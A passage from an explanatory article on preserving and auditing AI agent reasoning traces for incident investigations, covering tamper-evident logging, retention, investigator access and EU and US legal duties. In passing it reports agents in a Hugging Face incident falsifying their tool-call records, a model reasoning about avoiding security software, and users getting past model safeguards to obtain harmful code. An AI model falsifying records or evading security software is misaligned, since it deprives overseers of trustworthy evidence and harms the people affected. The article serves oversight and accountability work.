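| Timestamps | Only if the system adds them | Only if the system adds them |
| Retention | Cheap to store, but hazardous | Cheap and usually safer |
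| Independent access | Depends on the provider | Much easier to arrange |
| Link from reasoning to action | Good, if each step has a number | Weak, because a summary may merge steps |

A complete audit record includes every session and the whole of each trace. A developer could number its sessions in order so an auditor would notice if one were missing. The record also needs each session's prompts, tool calls and results. Financial Express reports that some of GPT-6 Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls, so an archive of only the traces would contain nothing for those runs.

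*Integrity* means that nobody has changed the record since the system made it. A standard method is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the text and that changes if the text does. Each new fingerprint also depends on the previous one:

fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), entry n)

H is the function that calculates each fingerprint. If someone later alters entry 3, fingerprint 3 no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. The developer could give the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour. That body would learn nothing about the traces but could later show whether the developer had changed them.

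A fingerprint can't show whether an entry was accurate when it was sealed. In the Hugging Face case, agents falsified some tool-call records before anyone could have sealed them, so the system that records tool calls has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

OpenAI has built a related protection into its newest models, though its purpose was to prevent copying. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, the system ties the hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone has altered an earlier message. For an audit, the system should instead save both versions and record the mismatch, because the attempt to change the history may itself be evidence.

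Timestamps would be easy to add. The METR team had to estimate when each action happened because its transcripts lacked them. If the system recorded the time of every step, investigators could establish which agent acted first.

*Retention* is mostly a problem of privacy and security, since text takes up little space. A million tokens of English is about 4 megabytes. If each of METR's 1,300 transcripts had five million tokens, the whole set would be about 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping everybody's traces for years would be hard to justify, because most of them belong to innocent people.

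A provider might therefore keep flagged sessions for years and delete the rest after a month or two. This would protect most customers, but it would destroy evidence of any misuse that the monitor had missed. If a victim discovered a theft after six months, investigators would find traces only from sessions the provider had flagged. Keeping a random sample for longer would help the provider estimate how often the monitor missed misuse, but the sample would rarely include the trace that a particular victim needed.

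Independent access shouldn't depend entirely on goodwill. The METR team was originally due to have two days of access, and it got more because OpenAI invited it back twice. Another company might not do so. A contract signed before any incident could specify who may investigate, which records they receive and what they may publish.

The *link from reasoning to action* requires numbering each block of reasoning and attaching the same number to the next tool call and its result. An auditor could then see that the model wrote about avoiding security software in step 14 and created the relevant file in step 15. The numbers would establish the order of events but wouldn't prove that the reasoning caused the action, since a model can give one reason and act on another.

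An auditor could still use summaries as an index, searching them to decide which raw traces to request. Summaries also expose less personal or dangerous material than the raw traces. But a second model writes them and may omit or misstate something, so the developer should keep the raw traces too.

### What investigators should ask for

Traces cover only some of the possible causes of an incident. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow from aviation investigators, who work back from an accident through pilots' errors, working conditions and management. Their framework divides causes into system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as the user's request and the available tools; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding the task. They then match these causes to the information needed to test them: activity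 logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools.

The framework covers incidents in general, including those with malicious users. In the password case, it might produce these hypotheses:

| Kind of cause | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training taught the model to accept claims about a user's job too easily | Training documents and tests on the same model |
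| Contextual | The man lied about his job | The prompt and his employer's records |
| Cognitive | The model wrongly concluded that he owned the computers | The raw trace |

The trace is most directly relevant to the third hypothesis. An auditor who saw only traces would probably blame the model's reasoning too often, because the evidence for the other causes would not be in the traces.

Ezell and colleagues note that voluntary incident databases usually lack chains of thought because developers consider them sensitive. They distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep and show investigators on request. This distinction suits harmful code well, because a public report can explain how the man got his program while the trace containing it stays in a protected archive.

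The Decoder reports that METR went further in a July 2026 proposal, calling for companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigations should establish how the agent's reasoning developed, whether the agent deceived people, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish basic facts sooner.

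A month later, METR's own team got some of the access on that list.

| What METR asked for in July | What its team had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 raw transcripts, with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to its questions from staff |
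| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour were outside the agreed scope |

The team did best on transcripts and worst on the access needed to test causes.

Most misuse cases would not require METR's full list. Police investigating the password program need the man's account, his prompts and the code, and perhaps the trace. The developer needs to rerun the request on the same model. Training data matters if many users are getting past the same safeguard.

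### What the law requires

The EU AI Act and the main US state laws on frontier developers require some companies to keep logs or report incidents, but they don't mention the chain of thought, so they leave open whether it belongs in the record.

The EU's logging duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. A general coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk, so the duty probably wouldn't cover the password program even then.

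Article 55(1)(c) separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. But "serious" means harm such as death, major damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so the theft of a few passwords might not qualify.

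The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these providers comes closest to covering traces. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft called for root-cause analysis without explaining what information to use. Under the final version, from July 2025, companies that sign should give independent evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable released models, where these exist. This provision helps evaluators test models but doesn't require companies to keep the traces of customers' sessions.

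California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. California also requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. A similar rule for incident traces would have suited the METR report, which gave the public paraphrases of passages that OpenAI still had.

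Testing before release may fall outside the EU duties. Küsters argues that the attack on Hugging Face probably fell outside them, because Article 2(8) excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market and Article 55(1)(c) applies to models already on the market. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

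His argument is strong for the unreleased model but may not cover the whole incident. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was already on the EU market, the reporting duty might cover their part. Article 2(8) also doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but a regulator might struggle to rely on that because OpenAI never intended its test to reach a real company. Küsters wants the Commission and the AI Office to settle how companies should report such incidents, through the Code of Practice, new guidance or a separate procedure.

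The gap matters less for misuse, because criminals mostly use models that are already on the market. Those cases lack a rule on how long providers must keep traces. A court can order a provider to hand over a trace it still has, but the order is useless if the provider deleted the trace after 30 days.
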